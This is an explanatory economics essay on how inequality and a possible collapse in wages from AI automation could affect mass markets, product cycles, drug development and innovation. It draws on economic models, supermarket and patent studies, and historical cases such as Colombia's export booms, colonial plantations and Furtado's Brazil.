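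Industry fails at both extremes of inequality. In a poor country with perfectly equal incomes, everyone can afford food and nothing else. If fewer than 5,000 people own everything, no chair factory can cover its set-up cost, however rich they are, because each person wants only one chair. Murphy and colleagues considered the second case more realistic and used their model to interpret several historical export booms.

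They also assumed that wages buy only food, so all the customers for manufactured goods own land or shares. That makes this old model of poor farming countries an unusually close match for an economy with almost no labor income. In the model, mass production requires enough owners to buy the goods, however little workers earn.

The match is imperfect because factories in the model run on human labor, so the wage cancels out of the formula. If machines did the factory work and wages collapsed, artisans' costs would fall but factories' costs would not. For example, if falling wages let artisans cut the price of a kitchen scale from $15 to $7, the factory would have to match that price. With fixed costs of $50 million, plus $5 per scale, it would need 25 million buyers to break even instead of 5 million. Very low wages could therefore keep some goods handmade, as long as making them didn't require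 expensive materials or premises.

### How luxuries become ordinary goods

Many mass-market goods started as luxuries. Economists call a good's spread from a few rich buyers to most households the *product cycle*. *The Macroeconomics of Model T* (Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller, 2013) gives dates for four American examples.

| Product | 1% of US households owned one | 50% owned one | Years between |
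|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1908 | 1924 | 16 |
| Refrigerator | 1925 | 1938 | 13 |
| Television | 1948 | 1953 | 5 |
| Computer | About 1980 | About 2000 | 20 |

In 1922 a General Electric refrigerator cost about $700, while a Model T cost $450. Rising incomes helped some of these products spread, especially television. But refrigerators reached half of all households during a period that included the Great Depression. A product can evidently spread while many people are losing income if it improves and gets cheaper fast enough. Most American workers still had jobs in the 1930s, though, so the example applies only to a large fall in wages.

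In *The Rise of Mass Consumption Societies* (2002), the economist Kiminori Matsuyama attributed the cycle to *learning by doing*, in which producers get better at making a product as they make more of it. Rich households buy a product first, giving producers the experience to lower costs until the next group can afford it. That group's purchases lower costs again. Cheaper goods also leave every household with more money for the next product on its list, so one industry after another expands.

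The figures below are invented to show how each group depends on the one above it.

| Buyers | Most they will pay | Cost when they start buying | Cost after several years of their purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 million | $1,000 | $900 | $500 |
| Next 9 million | $600 | $500 | $200 |
| Next 40 million | $250 | $200 | $100 |

If the middle group loses half its income and will pay only $300, the cost stays at $500. The 40 million households at the bottom then never get the product, even though their own incomes haven't changed. Perfect equality would also stop the process. If all 50 million households had the same income and would pay the average of these amounts, $328, nobody would buy at $900 and producers would never start learning. Matsuyama concluded that a mass-consumption society can develop only if incomes are neither too equal nor too unequal.

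This suggests that if wages collapse, who loses their income first may matter most. If AI replaced lawyers, managers and programmers before cleaners and carers, it would remove the customers whose purchases make new products affordable for everyone who earns less.

Companies can still get around the gap. A company that expects to keep the benefits of its own experience can sell at a loss for a few years if investors will fund the losses. Producers may also come to learn more from simulations and less from making things for customers, in which case costs could fall without a middle group of buyers.

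### Whether inequality speeds up innovation

Greater inequality changes the reward for inventing a product in two ways. Fewer people can afford the product, which economists call the *market-size effect*, but those who can will pay more for it, which is the *price effect*. Foellmi and Zweimüller (2006) found in *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations* that the price effect is stronger, so more inequality means faster innovation.

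Each inventor in the model has a monopoly and charges all customers the same price. Suppose a country has 30 million households, of which 1 million are rich. The rich will pay $100 for a gadget that costs $5 to make, and everyone else will pay $7. Selling only to the rich yields a profit of $95 million a year, and selling to everyone at $7 yields $60 million, so the inventor sells only to the rich. If economic growth raises what each group will pay by half, to $150 and $10.50, and the gadget still costs $5 to make, selling only to the rich yields $145 million and selling to everyone yields $165 million. The inventor then cuts the price from $150 to $10.50, and the gadget becomes a mass-market good.

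Moving income from poor to rich raises the inventor's profits in the early years, when only the rich are buying, and lowers them later. Later profits count for less because, at an interest rate of 5%, a $1 million loss twenty years from now offsets a gain of only $377,000 today. Poorer households also buy fewer goods, so some production workers can move into research. If inequality is low at the start, growth can speed up so much that the poor eventually gain from the transfer.

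They may wait a long time, though. In the model, the delay between a product's launch and its arrival in poorer households is

delay = −ln(n) ÷ g

where n is the share of available products that poorer households can afford and g is the economy's growth rate.

| Share of products that poorer households can afford | Delay if growth is 2% a year | Delay if growth is 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 years | 7 years |
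| 10% | 115 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 230 years | 46 years |

If automation made workers very poor but raised growth to 10%, new products might reach them after 46 years, not much longer than the 35 years in the first row. But the formula holds only if their incomes grow as fast as everyone else's. If wages kept falling as a share of output, n would keep shrinking and some products might never reach them.

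*Is Inequality Harmful for Innovation and Growth?* (Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2016) showed that the 2006 result depends on assuming that rich people can spend their money only on inventors' products. Under that assumption, nothing limits what an inventor can charge them. The 2016 model adds a traditional sector that makes substitutes at a higher cost. If a tailor will make a coat for $100, the inventor of a machine that makes a similar one for $40 can't charge a billionaire more than $100, even if the billionaire would pay $1,000 to avoid going without. Any further income the billionaire receives goes to tailors and other traditional producers.

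The effect of inequality then depends on who gains and who loses. Moving income from poorer to richer households still speeds up innovation if neither can yet afford every new product. If the richer households already buy all of them, innovation slows, because inventors lose poorer customers without selling more to richer ones. A collapse in wages would mostly move income in this second way, from people who still want ordinary products to owners who already have them.

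The 2006 result holds again if inventors' costs are far below those of traditional producers, because inventors can then raise prices a lot before anyone undercuts them. Automation would lower inventors' costs, but a collapse in wages would also lower the price a tailor charges. The price effect should be strongest for goods with no traditional substitute, such as a drug that adds ten years to a person's life, and weakest for goods that have one, such as coats.

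In two other models, greater equality also generally encourages innovation. Zweimüller and Brunner (2001), in *Innovation and Growth with Rich and Poor Consumers*, found that a more equal distribution of income generally encourages innovations that improve the quality of an existing product. In the model by Carvalho and colleagues, rich households have all the mass-market goods they want and don't buy less when prices rise. Greater inequality therefore lets mass-market firms charge higher markups, but they also sell fewer goods. Unless markups are already very high, the firms' profits fall and they develop fewer new products.

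Carvalho and colleagues estimate that rising inequality explains 40%, or about 0.2 percentage points, of the slowdown in US growth per person from 2.13% a year in the 1980s to 1.65% in the 2010s. Part of this effect arises because makers of exclusive goods hire workers away from other industries, which pushes up wages. That part would probably disappear in an economy with little demand for human work, so the estimate is a poor guide to how large the effect would be if labor income collapsed.

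### New luxuries or cheaper versions of old ones

In the models so far, an inventor reaches poorer buyers by cutting the price. *The Macroeconomics of Model T* (Foellmi and colleagues, 2014) adds a second kind of innovation. A company can invent a new luxury, or it can pay to develop a simpler version of an existing one, as Ford did with the car. The simpler version is lower in quality, but it costs so much less to make that it provides more quality per dollar of production cost.

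As with the railway's two classes of seat, a company that sells both versions has to charge less for the better one, so

yearly gain = poorer buyers × (cheap price − cheap unit cost) − richer buyers × price cut on the luxury version

A company might sell 100,000 household robots a year to rich households for $50,000 each. It could also make a simpler robot for $6,000 and sell it to 900,000 poorer households for $10,000. Rich households would value the simpler robot at $25,000, which is $15,000 more than its price, so the company would have to cut the luxury price to $35,000 to keep them from switching. It would earn $3.6 billion on the simpler robots but give up $1.5 billion in luxury revenue, for a net gain of $2.1 billion.

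If poorer households' incomes fall and they will pay only $7,000 for a simple robot, the company earns $0.9 billion on simple robots but loses $1.8 billion on luxury ones. It therefore stops making the simple robot, even though 900,000 households would pay $1,000 more than it costs to produce.

An outside company has no luxury sales to protect, so it would go ahead with a cheap version. In an extension of the model, Foellmi and colleagues found that outsiders develop all the cheap versions, and that more products get a cheap version than when a single company controls each product. They note that new products and their mass-market versions have often come from different firms, including in the car industry.

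A wider income gap leads to more new luxuries and fewer cheap versions. This speeds up growth if companies learn to be more productive mainly by inventing new products, as in the 2006 model, but slows it if they learn mainly by setting up mass production. The history of assembly lines suggests that manufacturers learned a great deal from mass production, but it is unclear whether that would still be true of factories designed and run by AI.

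### When a good stays a luxury

The robot example can show how poor workers would have to be before nobody makes the simple version. If developing it costs $1.8 billion and investors want a 10% annual return, or $180 million a year, that adds $200 to the cost of each simple robot. The table shows the lowest price that poorer households must be willing to pay. The figures in brackets show how far their incomes could fall before they stopped paying that price, assuming that the $10,000 they will pay today falls in proportion to their income.

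| Cost of making and developing the simple robot | Luxury maker launches it at | Outside company launches it at |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 each, $1.8 billion to develop | $8,080 (19%) | $6,200 (38%) |
| $6,000 each, nothing to develop | $7,900 (21%) | $6,000 (40%) |
| $600 each, $1.8 billion to develop | $3,220 (68%) | $800 (92%) |

At today's production costs, a fall in incomes of between a fifth and two-fifths is enough to keep the robot a luxury. Free development would barely change that, because development costs are a small part of the price when spread over 900,000 buyers a year. Cheaper production and competition would make a much larger difference. If automation also cut the cost of making a robot by 90%, an outside company would still sell to workers who had lost 90% of their income, but not to those who had lost 95%.

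Foellmi and colleagues found something similar when they let the cost of developing cheap versions fall to almost nothing. Every company then adopts the cheaper technology, but some still charge a high price and sell only to the rich.

### Cheap design, small batches and exports

Fixed costs matter much more for products with few buyers. Rich customers help pay for the design of anything they also want, such as a phone or a film, and poorer buyers then only have to cover the cost of their own copy. Poorer buyers must cover the full design cost of products that rich customers don't want, such as a stove for homes with unreliable electricity or a mathematics course in a language that few owners speak. If 200,000 households would pay $7 for such a course and each copy costs almost nothing, a publisher can spend up to $1.4 million on developing it. A course that costs $5 million to write would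 not get made, but AI might write it for much less.

Shops already sell more products that only small groups of people buy. Neiman and Vavra (2023), in *The Rise of Niche Consumption*, found that American households were spending more of their money in each product category on a few favorites, while the combined spending of all households was becoming less concentrated. Both can happen if households choose different favorites. For example, of two families who used to split their purchases between the same two brands of milk, one may now buy mostly oat milk and the other mostly lactose-free milk. Neiman and Vavra's slides show that stores stocked more varieties in 2016 than in 2004, and they use a model to attribute the change in spending to this growing choice. They estimate that finding products closer to their tastes made households better off by about half a percent a year in the categories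 studied.

The growth of niche products is encouraging because it suggests that makers can recover fixed costs from fewer buyers, but it is weak evidence about markets for the poor. A new flavor of yogurt uses the same factory as the old ones, so it costs far less to launch than a new kind of product. Niche products also serve people with unusual tastes, who may be willing to pay extra, whereas people who have lost their wages have ordinary tastes and very little money.

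Small-batch production has the same limitation. A workshop of general-purpose robots might make kitchen scales for $12 each with no set-up cost. For customers who will pay $15, the workshop would be cheaper than the $50 million factory for up to about 7 million scales. Customers who can pay only $7 could not buy from it. They would need either the factory and a total of 25 million buyers, or a workshop whose energy and materials cost less than $7 per scale.

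Exports can replace missing customers at home. Murphy and colleagues note that with free and costless trade, a country's income distribution would not affect whether it could support a factory, because the factory could sell to the whole world. But according to research they cite, developing countries sold 80% to 90% of their manufacturing output at home. Cheap imported machinery also reduces the number of buyers a country needs to justify a factory.

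If wages collapsed in only some countries, companies there could keep producing for customers elsewhere. If they collapsed everywhere, no foreign mass market would be left, but there would be billions of poor people to sell to. Two billion households paying 2.5 cents more than the unit cost would cover the kitchen scale's $50 million fixed cost. For a product that everyone wants and companies can sell worldwide, the fixed cost would hardly matter, and workers would get the product if they could pay for its materials and energy.

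In practice, tariffs, shipping costs, safety rules and languages divide the world market into smaller ones, each with its own fixed costs. AI could lower these costs a good deal, because translating manuals, adapting software and preparing regulatory paperwork are mostly office work. It can do less about the cost of separate safety trials, warehouses or tariffs.

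## Which buyers new products are developed for

Models of mass markets differ on whether inventors do better with a few rich customers or many ordinary ones. Supermarket sales, drug approvals and patents show how companies responded when spending power shifted between groups of buyers. Most of those buyers, or the governments and insurers paying for them, still relied on wages, so this evidence is a better guide to a modest shift in income than to a collapse in wages.

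### Premium and budget goods in American shops

In the United States, organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015. Demand from higher-income households was rising, and organic food sales grew by 11.2% a year, four times as fast as food sales overall. Jaravel (2018) argues in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* that many goods followed the same pattern. When richer households spend more on a type of product, companies launch new versions of it, and the added competition holds down the prices of existing ones.

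The study uses data from about 50,000 households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases between 2004 and 2015. Prices of products that stayed on the market from one year to the next rose by 1.87% a year for the poorest fifth of households and 1.21% for the richest fifth, a gap of 0.66 percentage points. New products made up almost 10% of the richest fifth's spending and about 8% of the poorest fifth's. Counting the benefit of having those products to choose from widens the gap to 0.88 points. Over eleven years, the 0.66-point gap raises the cost of the poorest fifth's shopping by about 7% relative to the richest fifth's, and the 0.88-point gap raises it by about 10%.

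Part of the gap comes from rich and poor households buying different products, and most of that part comes from which narrow categories they buy from. Differences between broad departments, such as food and cosmetics, account for only 13% of it, while differences between 1,042 narrow categories, such as ricotta cheese or tomato puree, account for 66%. Jaravel raised this to 89% by also splitting each category into ten price levels, so about a fifth comes from whether households choose cheap or expensive versions.

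Scanned goods make up about 13% of the poorest fifth's spending and less than 5% of the richest fifth's. In data on everything households buy, including housing and health care, the gap was only about 0.35 points. Those data put premium and budget versions of a product in the same category, so they may miss part of the gap.

### Whether demand causes the new products

Innovation can cause demand, since a product may sell well because it has improved. To rule this out, Jaravel needed changes in demand that the products themselves hadn't caused. Jaravel sorted households into 7,326 groups by age, education, race, state and whether they had children, recorded what each group bought at the start of the period, and used census data to measure how fast each group grew. If retired people drink a lot of a certain tea and their numbers rise, demand for that tea should grow even if the tea stays the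 same.

Each extra percentage point of annual growth in demand lowered inflation on existing products by 0.42 points, or by 0.62 points when Jaravel also counted new products. Lower markups explained between half and all of the effect on existing products, depending on how the study modeled competition. The main weakness of the method is that some growing groups may be unusually hard to develop products for. Older people, for example, may be slower to try new things, but the effect remained when Jaravel compared only households of the same age.

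Prices responded to a market's growth rather than its size. Jaravel compared states and found that products with more customers in 2006 had no faster growth in variety and no lower inflation afterwards. A growing market is profitable to enter until enough companies have entered. By then it has more customers, but more sellers share them. If wages collapsed, companies would therefore introduce fewer new budget products mainly while workers' spending was shrinking. Once spending settled at its lower level, the decline should stop, though workers would be left with fewer products.

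Between 2004 and 2015, incomes grew fastest at the top, which raised demand for premium goods. Jaravel's estimates imply that these income changes would produce an inflation gap of 0.34 percentage points a year. That is 52% of the full 0.66-point gap and 71% of the part found by grouping products by narrow category and price level.

In the earlier example with output held at 100, mass-market sales fell by almost a third. If that took ten years, demand would shrink by 3.8% a year, and the same estimate suggests that inflation on those goods would be roughly 1.6 percentage points higher than with steady demand. The estimate may be less reliable for falling demand, because population changes in Jaravel's data were raising demand for the average product by 1.3% a year, and few products faced a decline. Companies that already own a factory might respond to falling sales by cutting prices.

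### When an inflation gap is misleading

Higher inflation for poor households may not mean that they gain less from innovation. Suppose a phone's price falls from $1,000 to $300 while only rich people buy it. Poorer people start buying it at $300, and the price then falls to $250. A price index records a 70% fall for the rich and a 17% fall for the poor, because it counts price changes only while a household is buying the product. But the poor also benefit from the earlier fall, since without it they would not have a phone.

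Oberfield (2023), in *Inequality and Measured Growth*, models an economy where this happens with every product. As incomes grow, all households keep moving to more advanced goods. The rich spend more, so producers get more practice making the goods the rich buy, and the costs of those goods fall faster. Measured inflation is permanently higher for the poorer half of households, yet living standards rise at the same rate for everyone. Inflation for the poor can even be low because a good's price fell only after they started buying it, which means they paid more for it in the meantime.

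The strength of this objection to Jaravel's conclusion depends on how quickly products reach poorer buyers, and supermarket products reach them slowly. Jaravel found little sign that products start with the rich and spread to poorer buyers, though this pattern may be more common with cars and electronics. In *Transforming Luxuries into Necessities*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did find this pattern in similar data. In the twelve years after a company starts selling a type of product, its price falls by about 21% and the average buyer's place in the income distribution drops by four percentiles. At that pace, the average buyer's place would take 75 years to fall from the 75th percentile to the 50th.

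Oberfield's result also requires poorer households' incomes to keep growing, so that they can eventually buy the goods that richer people have made cheaper. A household whose wages are falling returns to goods it had given up. Those goods are cheap because of past progress, but the household gains from progress in newer goods only if those goods' prices fall faster than its income.

### How new medicines follow the market

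Drug approvals are a useful second test because a new medicine is a clearer case of invention than a new barcode. People of different ages also need different medicines, so changes in the population's age mix again shift demand for reasons unrelated to the products. As baby boomers aged, the US market shrank for drugs used mostly by young people and grew for drugs used in middle age. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found that approvals moved the same way. A 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs.

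The *potential* market is what people would spend if the number and incomes of people in each age group changed but their habits did not. When the potential market grew by 1%, actual spending grew by about 4%, so the number of new drugs increased roughly in proportion to actual spending.

Later estimates are smaller. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) studied worldwide drug sales, using data on deaths and national income to isolate changes in demand. They found that a 1% larger market leads to only 0.23% more new drugs, and they put most earlier estimates near 0.5%. One reason may be that companies find the easiest drugs first, so each later one costs more to discover. New competitors also reduce profits. By this estimate, each additional drug requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue. About half of that is left after manufacturing and distribution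 to cover a development cost of $0.8–1 billion.

The difference between these estimates matters when a market shrinks a lot. The table shows how many fewer new drugs each estimate would imply if it held for such large falls. No study has tested whether the estimates do hold in that range.

| Fall in spending on a type of drug | Fewer new drugs, at 0.23% per 1% | Fewer new drugs, at 0.5% per 1% | Fewer new drugs, in proportion to spending |
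|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 29% | 50% |
| 80% | 31% | 55% | 80% |
| 95% | 50% | 78% | 95% |

Spending on drugs might not fall as far as wages, since governments and insurers fund much of it. But they get that money largely from taxes on pay and from employers, so they would need other sources.

Demand seems to affect drug development more than it affects the underlying science. Medicare Part D, a US program that subsidizes medicines for elderly and disabled people, greatly enlarged the market for certain drugs. Companies then ran more early-stage clinical trials in those areas, according to an earlier study that Dubois and colleagues describe. But Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no effect on biomedical research during the program's first decade (*Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*). A collapse in workers' spending might therefore leave scientists studying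 the same diseases while companies developed fewer of their discoveries into treatments for workers.

### Diseases that only poor people get

Around a billion people a year suffer from neglected tropical diseases, mostly in poor countries. In 2021 drug companies spent $580 million on research into neglected diseases, or 58 cents for each of those people, according to *Profits First, Health Second*, a commentary on the industry. They spent $35.3 billion on rare diseases, or about $100 per patient. The real gap is wider, because the $580 million also covers diseases such as tuberculosis that are not classed as neglected tropical diseases. Ability to pay is probably the main reason for the gap, but US law also gives companies special incentives to work on rare diseases.

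Of 850 new medical products registered between 2000 and 2011, only 37 were for neglected diseases. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* reports that 25 of the 37 were new forms or new uses of existing medicines, eight were vaccines or other biological products, and four contained a new chemical compound. The 20 largest drug companies now have more than twice as many medicines in development for low- and middle-income countries as in 2014, although five of them run 63% of the most urgent projects.

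Governments fund most research on neglected diseases. Total funding was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak, and governments supplied 63% of it, a record low, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). DNDi, a non-profit that develops medicines for these diseases, says that private companies rarely invest in neglected tropical diseases unless public or charitable donors also contribute.

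Rich people seldom catch these diseases, so there are no early buyers to pay for research into treatments. Without that research, no treatment can start as a luxury and later become cheap enough for the mass market, as new products usually do.

Unlike patients with neglected diseases, workers in a rich country who lost their wages would mostly have the same illnesses as the owners of capital. Owners would still pay for research on cancer and heart disease, and another pill often costs little to make. Workers would be more like patients with neglected diseases when they needed something that owners did not, such as treatment for an illness caused by bad housing.

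### Two studies of patents and rich customers

Du and colleagues linked barcodes to 44,030 companies, and those companies to their patents. They counted households with incomes over $100,000, roughly the top tenth, as rich. In a typical year between 2004 and 2016, companies that relied more on rich customers filed four to six times as many patents per dollar of sales as other companies.

This ratio probably overstates the difference. It divides all of a company's patents by only the sales that households scanned, and the companies with the most patents include LG Electronics, Microsoft and Apple. An electronics maker that sells a few chargers in supermarkets and holds thousands of patents on other products would look extraordinarily innovative. If its customers are somewhat richer than average, it pushes up the ratio.

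Their estimate of how inequality affects patenting avoids this problem by following the same companies over time. They predicted each state's inequality from its 2004 level and later trends in other states, then used where each company sold its products to calculate its exposure to that inequality. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher filed about 5.3% fewer patent applications. The reduction was 8.7% among companies that sold more to poor households and close to zero among the rest. Most of their alternative estimates are statistically significant only at the weak 10% level, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

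Carvalho and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about rich buyers. They examined nearly everything that 604,499 households bought and credited each purchase with the patents of the company that received the money, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. By this measure, what the richest 1% bought was 35% less innovation-intensive than what everyone else bought. The difference was 22% when they used the estimated value of patents, which they had only for publicly traded companies.

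### How both results can be right

The two studies define rich households differently, but this explains only part of the disagreement. In Carvalho and colleagues' data, the share of spending that goes to companies with patents already drops from 45% to 35% within the top tenth, the group Du and colleagues call rich.

How a family divides its spending among types of purchase matters more than which product it picks within each type. A rich family can buy the most innovative shampoo in the shop and still spend most of its money on restaurants, private schools and household staff. The invented figures below give each type of purchase an innovation score per $1,000 spent.

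| Type of purchase | Ordinary household | Rich household |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged goods | $9,000 at a score of 1 | $18,000 at a score of 2 |
| Phones, cars and other mass-market goods | $31,000 at a score of 2 | $122,000 at a score of 2 |
| Personal services and other exclusive goods | $20,000 at a score of 0 | $220,000 at a score of 0 |
| Average score | 1.18 | 0.78 |

The rich household buys packaged goods that are twice as innovative as the ordinary household's, as in Du and colleagues' study, but its spending as a whole is about a third less innovative, as in Carvalho and colleagues' study. It still supports about four times as much innovation as the ordinary household, 280 points compared with 71, but six ordinary households would spend the same amount and support 426 points. Moving income from six ordinary households to one rich household therefore reduces the reward for innovation,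 even though companies that sell packaged goods to the rich are more innovative.

The studies also count different companies' patents. A barcode identifies a product's maker, while a bank or card record usually names the shop. If a family buys a razor at a supermarket, Du and colleagues count the razor company's patents and Carvalho and colleagues count the supermarket's. Someone who orders everything from a large online retailer therefore looks innovative in Carvalho and colleagues' study, whatever they order, because the retailer holds many patents.

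Patents are also a poor measure of progress in much of what rich people buy. Chefs seldom patent new dishes, and surgeons seldom patent improved operations. Supermarket brands seldom patent new yogurt flavors either, though Jaravel would count each one as a new product. Innovation can also shift toward whatever people spend more on. Comin and Mestieri (2025), in *The Structural Transformation of Innovation*, found that since the 1850s it has moved from farming to manufacturing and more recently to services. If owners received most of an economy's income, their spending might draw inventors into exclusive services that have few patents today.

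### From satisfied customers to fewer inventions

Rich households in Carvalho and colleagues' model already have all the mass-market goods they want, so small price changes don't affect how much they buy. Each company has a monopoly on its own product and charges

price = ν × unit cost ÷ (1 − (ν − 1) × R)

where ν is the markup it would choose if no customers were satiated, and R is the quantity that satiated households buy divided by the quantity that everyone else buys. When income moves to the top, the satiated households buy no more than before and the others buy less. R rises, and so does the price.

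Suppose a product costs $1 to make, ν is 1.3, and owners buy 10 million units whatever the price. The table shows the formula's results as workers' spending on the product falls.

| Workers' spending ($ million) | Price | Units sold (million) | Profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.36 | 83.8 | 29.8 |
| 50 | $1.42 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| 26 | $1.59 | 26.3 | 15.6 |
| 20 | $1.77 | 21.3 | 16.4 |
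| 16 | $2.25 | 17.1 | 21.3 |

Profit falls by nearly half as workers' spending drops from $100 million to $26 million, because the higher price doesn't make up for the lost sales. After that, profit starts to rise, because few workers are left in the market and the company does better by charging the owners more. Carvalho and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the model, greater inequality lowers profits as long as the markup is below 2ν − 1, which is 1.6 in this example.

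The main result therefore applies to a large fall in wages but not necessarily to a near-total collapse. If workers spent less than about $15.6 million, the formula would set no upper limit on the price. In practice, owners would eventually buy less or switch to a substitute, such as a coat from a tailor, and profits after a collapse would depend on when they did so.

The last step leads from profits to growth. Companies keep inventing products until the return on a new one equals the interest rate:

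profit per product ÷ cost of inventing it = interest rate = growth rate + households' impatience

Impatience is the extra return households require for waiting to consume. In the version of the model matched to the United States around 1980, growth is 2%, impatience is 1% and the interest rate is 3%. If profits per product fell by 10%, the interest rate would fall to 2.7% and growth to 1.7%.

Carvalho and colleagues estimate that inequality explains 40% of the US growth slowdown. Their calculation raises the top 1%'s share of income from 10% to 20% and assumes that makers of exclusive goods never invent new ones. But in their own data, companies that sell mainly to the top 1% do patent inventions, with about half as many citation-weighted patents as other companies. The slowdown and the rise in inequality may also share a cause. *Market power, growth, and wealth inequality* (Impullitti and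 Rendahl, 2025) models a single force that raises markups, slows productivity growth and concentrates wealth. If that is what happened, some of the slowdown would have occurred even if inequality had not risen.

Carvalho and colleagues also ask who would buy the mass-produced goods of innovative companies if the gains from automation went to a small number of households. They argue that investment and growth need the scale that mass consumption provides. But the economy in their model is still far from that situation. Labor earns about 70% of income, and everyone starts with assets in proportion to their earning ability, so even the richest households live largely on pay.

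Their growth formula also allows a more hopeful outcome, because growth depends on profit relative to the cost of invention. If AI halved the cost of developing a product, profits per product could fall by half without slowing growth. Companies would then keep inventing mass-market goods, but workers would benefit only from the ones they could still afford.

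## High-inequality economies, past and present

In many past economies, most people had little to spend. A small group usually owned the land, the mines or even the workers, and everyone else spent nearly all their income on food. The rich still needed people to work for them, unlike in an economy run by machines, but these cases show what businesses made and imported when few households could buy more than the basics.

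### Colombia's two export booms

Colombia's tobacco exports boomed in the 1850s and 1860s, but little industry followed. Its coffee exports boomed from about 1880 to 1915, and manufacturing grew too. Murphy and colleagues, following a 1970 study by Harbison, trace the difference to how the two crops grow.

Tobacco needed large plantations with the methods of the time, so the export income went to a few owners, who spent it on foreign travel, foreign schooling and imported luxuries. Colombian artisans lost business, and no other local industry grew to replace them. Coffee grew well on small family farms, many of them in the Antioquia region. The farm families bought everyday goods that Colombian factories could make cheaply in large numbers.

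Colombia's tobacco boom was worse for local producers than Murphy and colleagues' model would suggest. In that model, the rich give artisans work, but Colombia's planters bought their luxuries abroad, so the money left the country.

Comparing two booms in one country rules out many differences in law and culture. But the booms began about thirty years apart, and a Colombian mill owner in 1900 could buy better machinery than one in 1860. Tariffs and transport had changed too, so the way coffee income was spread probably explains only part of the later industrial growth.

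### Plantations and family farms

In *Factor Endowments, Institutions, and Differential Paths of Growth Among New World Economies*, Engerman and Sokoloff make a similar comparison across European colonies in the Americas. In the Caribbean, Brazil and the southern mainland colonies, the soil and climate suited sugar, coffee, rice, tobacco and cotton, which planters grew most cheaply on large estates with enslaved workers. Farther north, farmers raised grain and livestock, and large farms had no cost advantage over small ones, so most farms were family-sized.

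Britain ruled both Jamaica and New England, so British law and customs can't explain the contrast. Average wealth can't explain it either. The table gives Engerman and Sokoloff's figures for about 1774. Property here means land, buildings, tools and other possessions, but not enslaved people.

| Region | Property per resident | Property per free resident |
|---|---|---|
| New England | £36 | £38 |
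| Middle Atlantic colonies | £40 | £44 |
| Southern mainland colonies | £36 | £62 |
| Jamaica | £43 | £754 |

Jamaica had slightly more property per resident than New England, but about twenty times as much per free resident. If slaveholders' claims on enslaved people are also counted as wealth, Jamaica's figure rises to £1,200 per free resident.

Jamaica produced sugar for export and imported most manufactured goods. Many plantation owners lived in Britain and spent their profits there. Planters bought coarse cloth, shoes and salted fish in bulk for the people they enslaved. People without any income therefore used cheap standardized goods, but planters chose the quality, and they paid for these goods because they needed a workforce.

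Europeans valued the northern colonies much less than the sugar islands, but the north industrialized first. Engerman and Sokoloff report that output per worker in thirteen manufacturing industries in the American Northeast grew roughly 2.2% to 2.7% a year between 1820 and 1860. Most of the gains came from better organization, methods and designs rather than expensive new machines. Firms near large markets divided their work into more specialized jobs and made more standardized products, though they used about as much capital per worker as other firms.

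Patents also rose quickly in places that gained access to a canal, and inventors came from a wider range of occupations. This is good evidence that reaching more buyers encourages invention, but weaker evidence about equality, because a canal brings customers, materials and competitors to a district regardless of how income is distributed there.

Engerman and Sokoloff also give politics a large role. Where a few families owned most of the land, they could shape land and immigration rules so that they kept it. Nunn (2007), in *Slavery, Inequality, and Economic Development in the Americas*, tested the wider argument and found that places that relied more on slavery later developed less. That correlation doesn't show that unequal spending power was the cause, since slavery could have held back development in many other ways.

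### Standardized goods in America and fine goods in Britain

Visitors to the 1851 Great Exhibition in London's Crystal Palace could compare American and British manufacturing. According to the exhibition catalogue, Americans concentrated on "articles suited for the wants of a whole people" and rarely spent months of labor on a single luxury object.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whose 1972 book Murphy and colleagues draw on, attributed the contrast to differences in their customers. English makers of rifles and cutlery served an upper class that cared about fine workmanship and was too small to support mass production. American makers sold plain, standardized versions to many fairly prosperous farmers. American builders did the same with houses, quickly putting up what an English architect called "bare, bald white cubes" from light timber frames.

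Ordinary farmers had bought manufactured goods since colonial times. Breen's *An Empire of Goods* describes a peddler who brought goods from Boston to the village of Berwick, where one woman bought muslin, thread and black silk, and another bought only a pair of garters. Nobody spent more than a few pennies. But colonists imported many of their manufactured goods from Britain, so broad demand in one country could support workshops in another for a long time.

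Britain also had mass production, and by 1851 its cotton mills were supplying cheap cloth to customers around the world. Rosenberg's contrast therefore applies to particular consumer goods rather than to British industry as a whole. Exports could also make up for a narrow market at home.

Other explanations start with the supply of workers. *Manufacturing and Mechanization* points out that 80% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1860. Cheap farmland kept people out of the factories, wages were high, and manufacturers looked for labor-saving machines. *Agricultural Seasonality and the Organization of Manufacturing During Early Industrialization* also emphasizes the abundance of land. American farmers concentrated less on grain than British farmers did, and American manufacturing took place in central plants even before most plants had much machinery, whereas many people in Britain made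 goods at home.

These explanations are hard to separate because cheap land made farmers into customers and also made factory workers scarce. A young man who could start his own farm would accept a factory job only at a good wage, and either choice left him able to buy a rifle. If machines replaced most workers, manufacturers would no longer need high wages to push them to mechanize, but they would still need customers.

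### Furtado's forecast and Brazil's boom

In 1966 the Brazilian economist Celso Furtado argued that inequality was pushing Latin American industry into stagnation. Governments had encouraged local factories to replace imports, and many of the new factories made cars and appliances for people who wanted to live like rich Americans. The factories used expensive foreign technology, employed few workers and had few customers.

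Serrano, Carvalho and Summa (2026), in *The pioneering contributions of Maria da Conceição Tavares*, set out the growth formula behind his argument:

growth rate = share of output saved ÷ capital needed per dollar of yearly output

Suppose a country saves 18% of its output and needs $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so it grows by 6% a year. Higher profits raise saving to 20%, but the new car factories raise the capital requirement to $5. Growth then falls to 4%, even though the country saves more.

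According to Carvalho and Campos's *Foreign capital and national development* (2024), Furtado thought Chile and Argentina would tend to stagnate because their markets were too small for the new industries. In a larger country such as Brazil, he expected income to become more concentrated until enough people could afford what the factories made.

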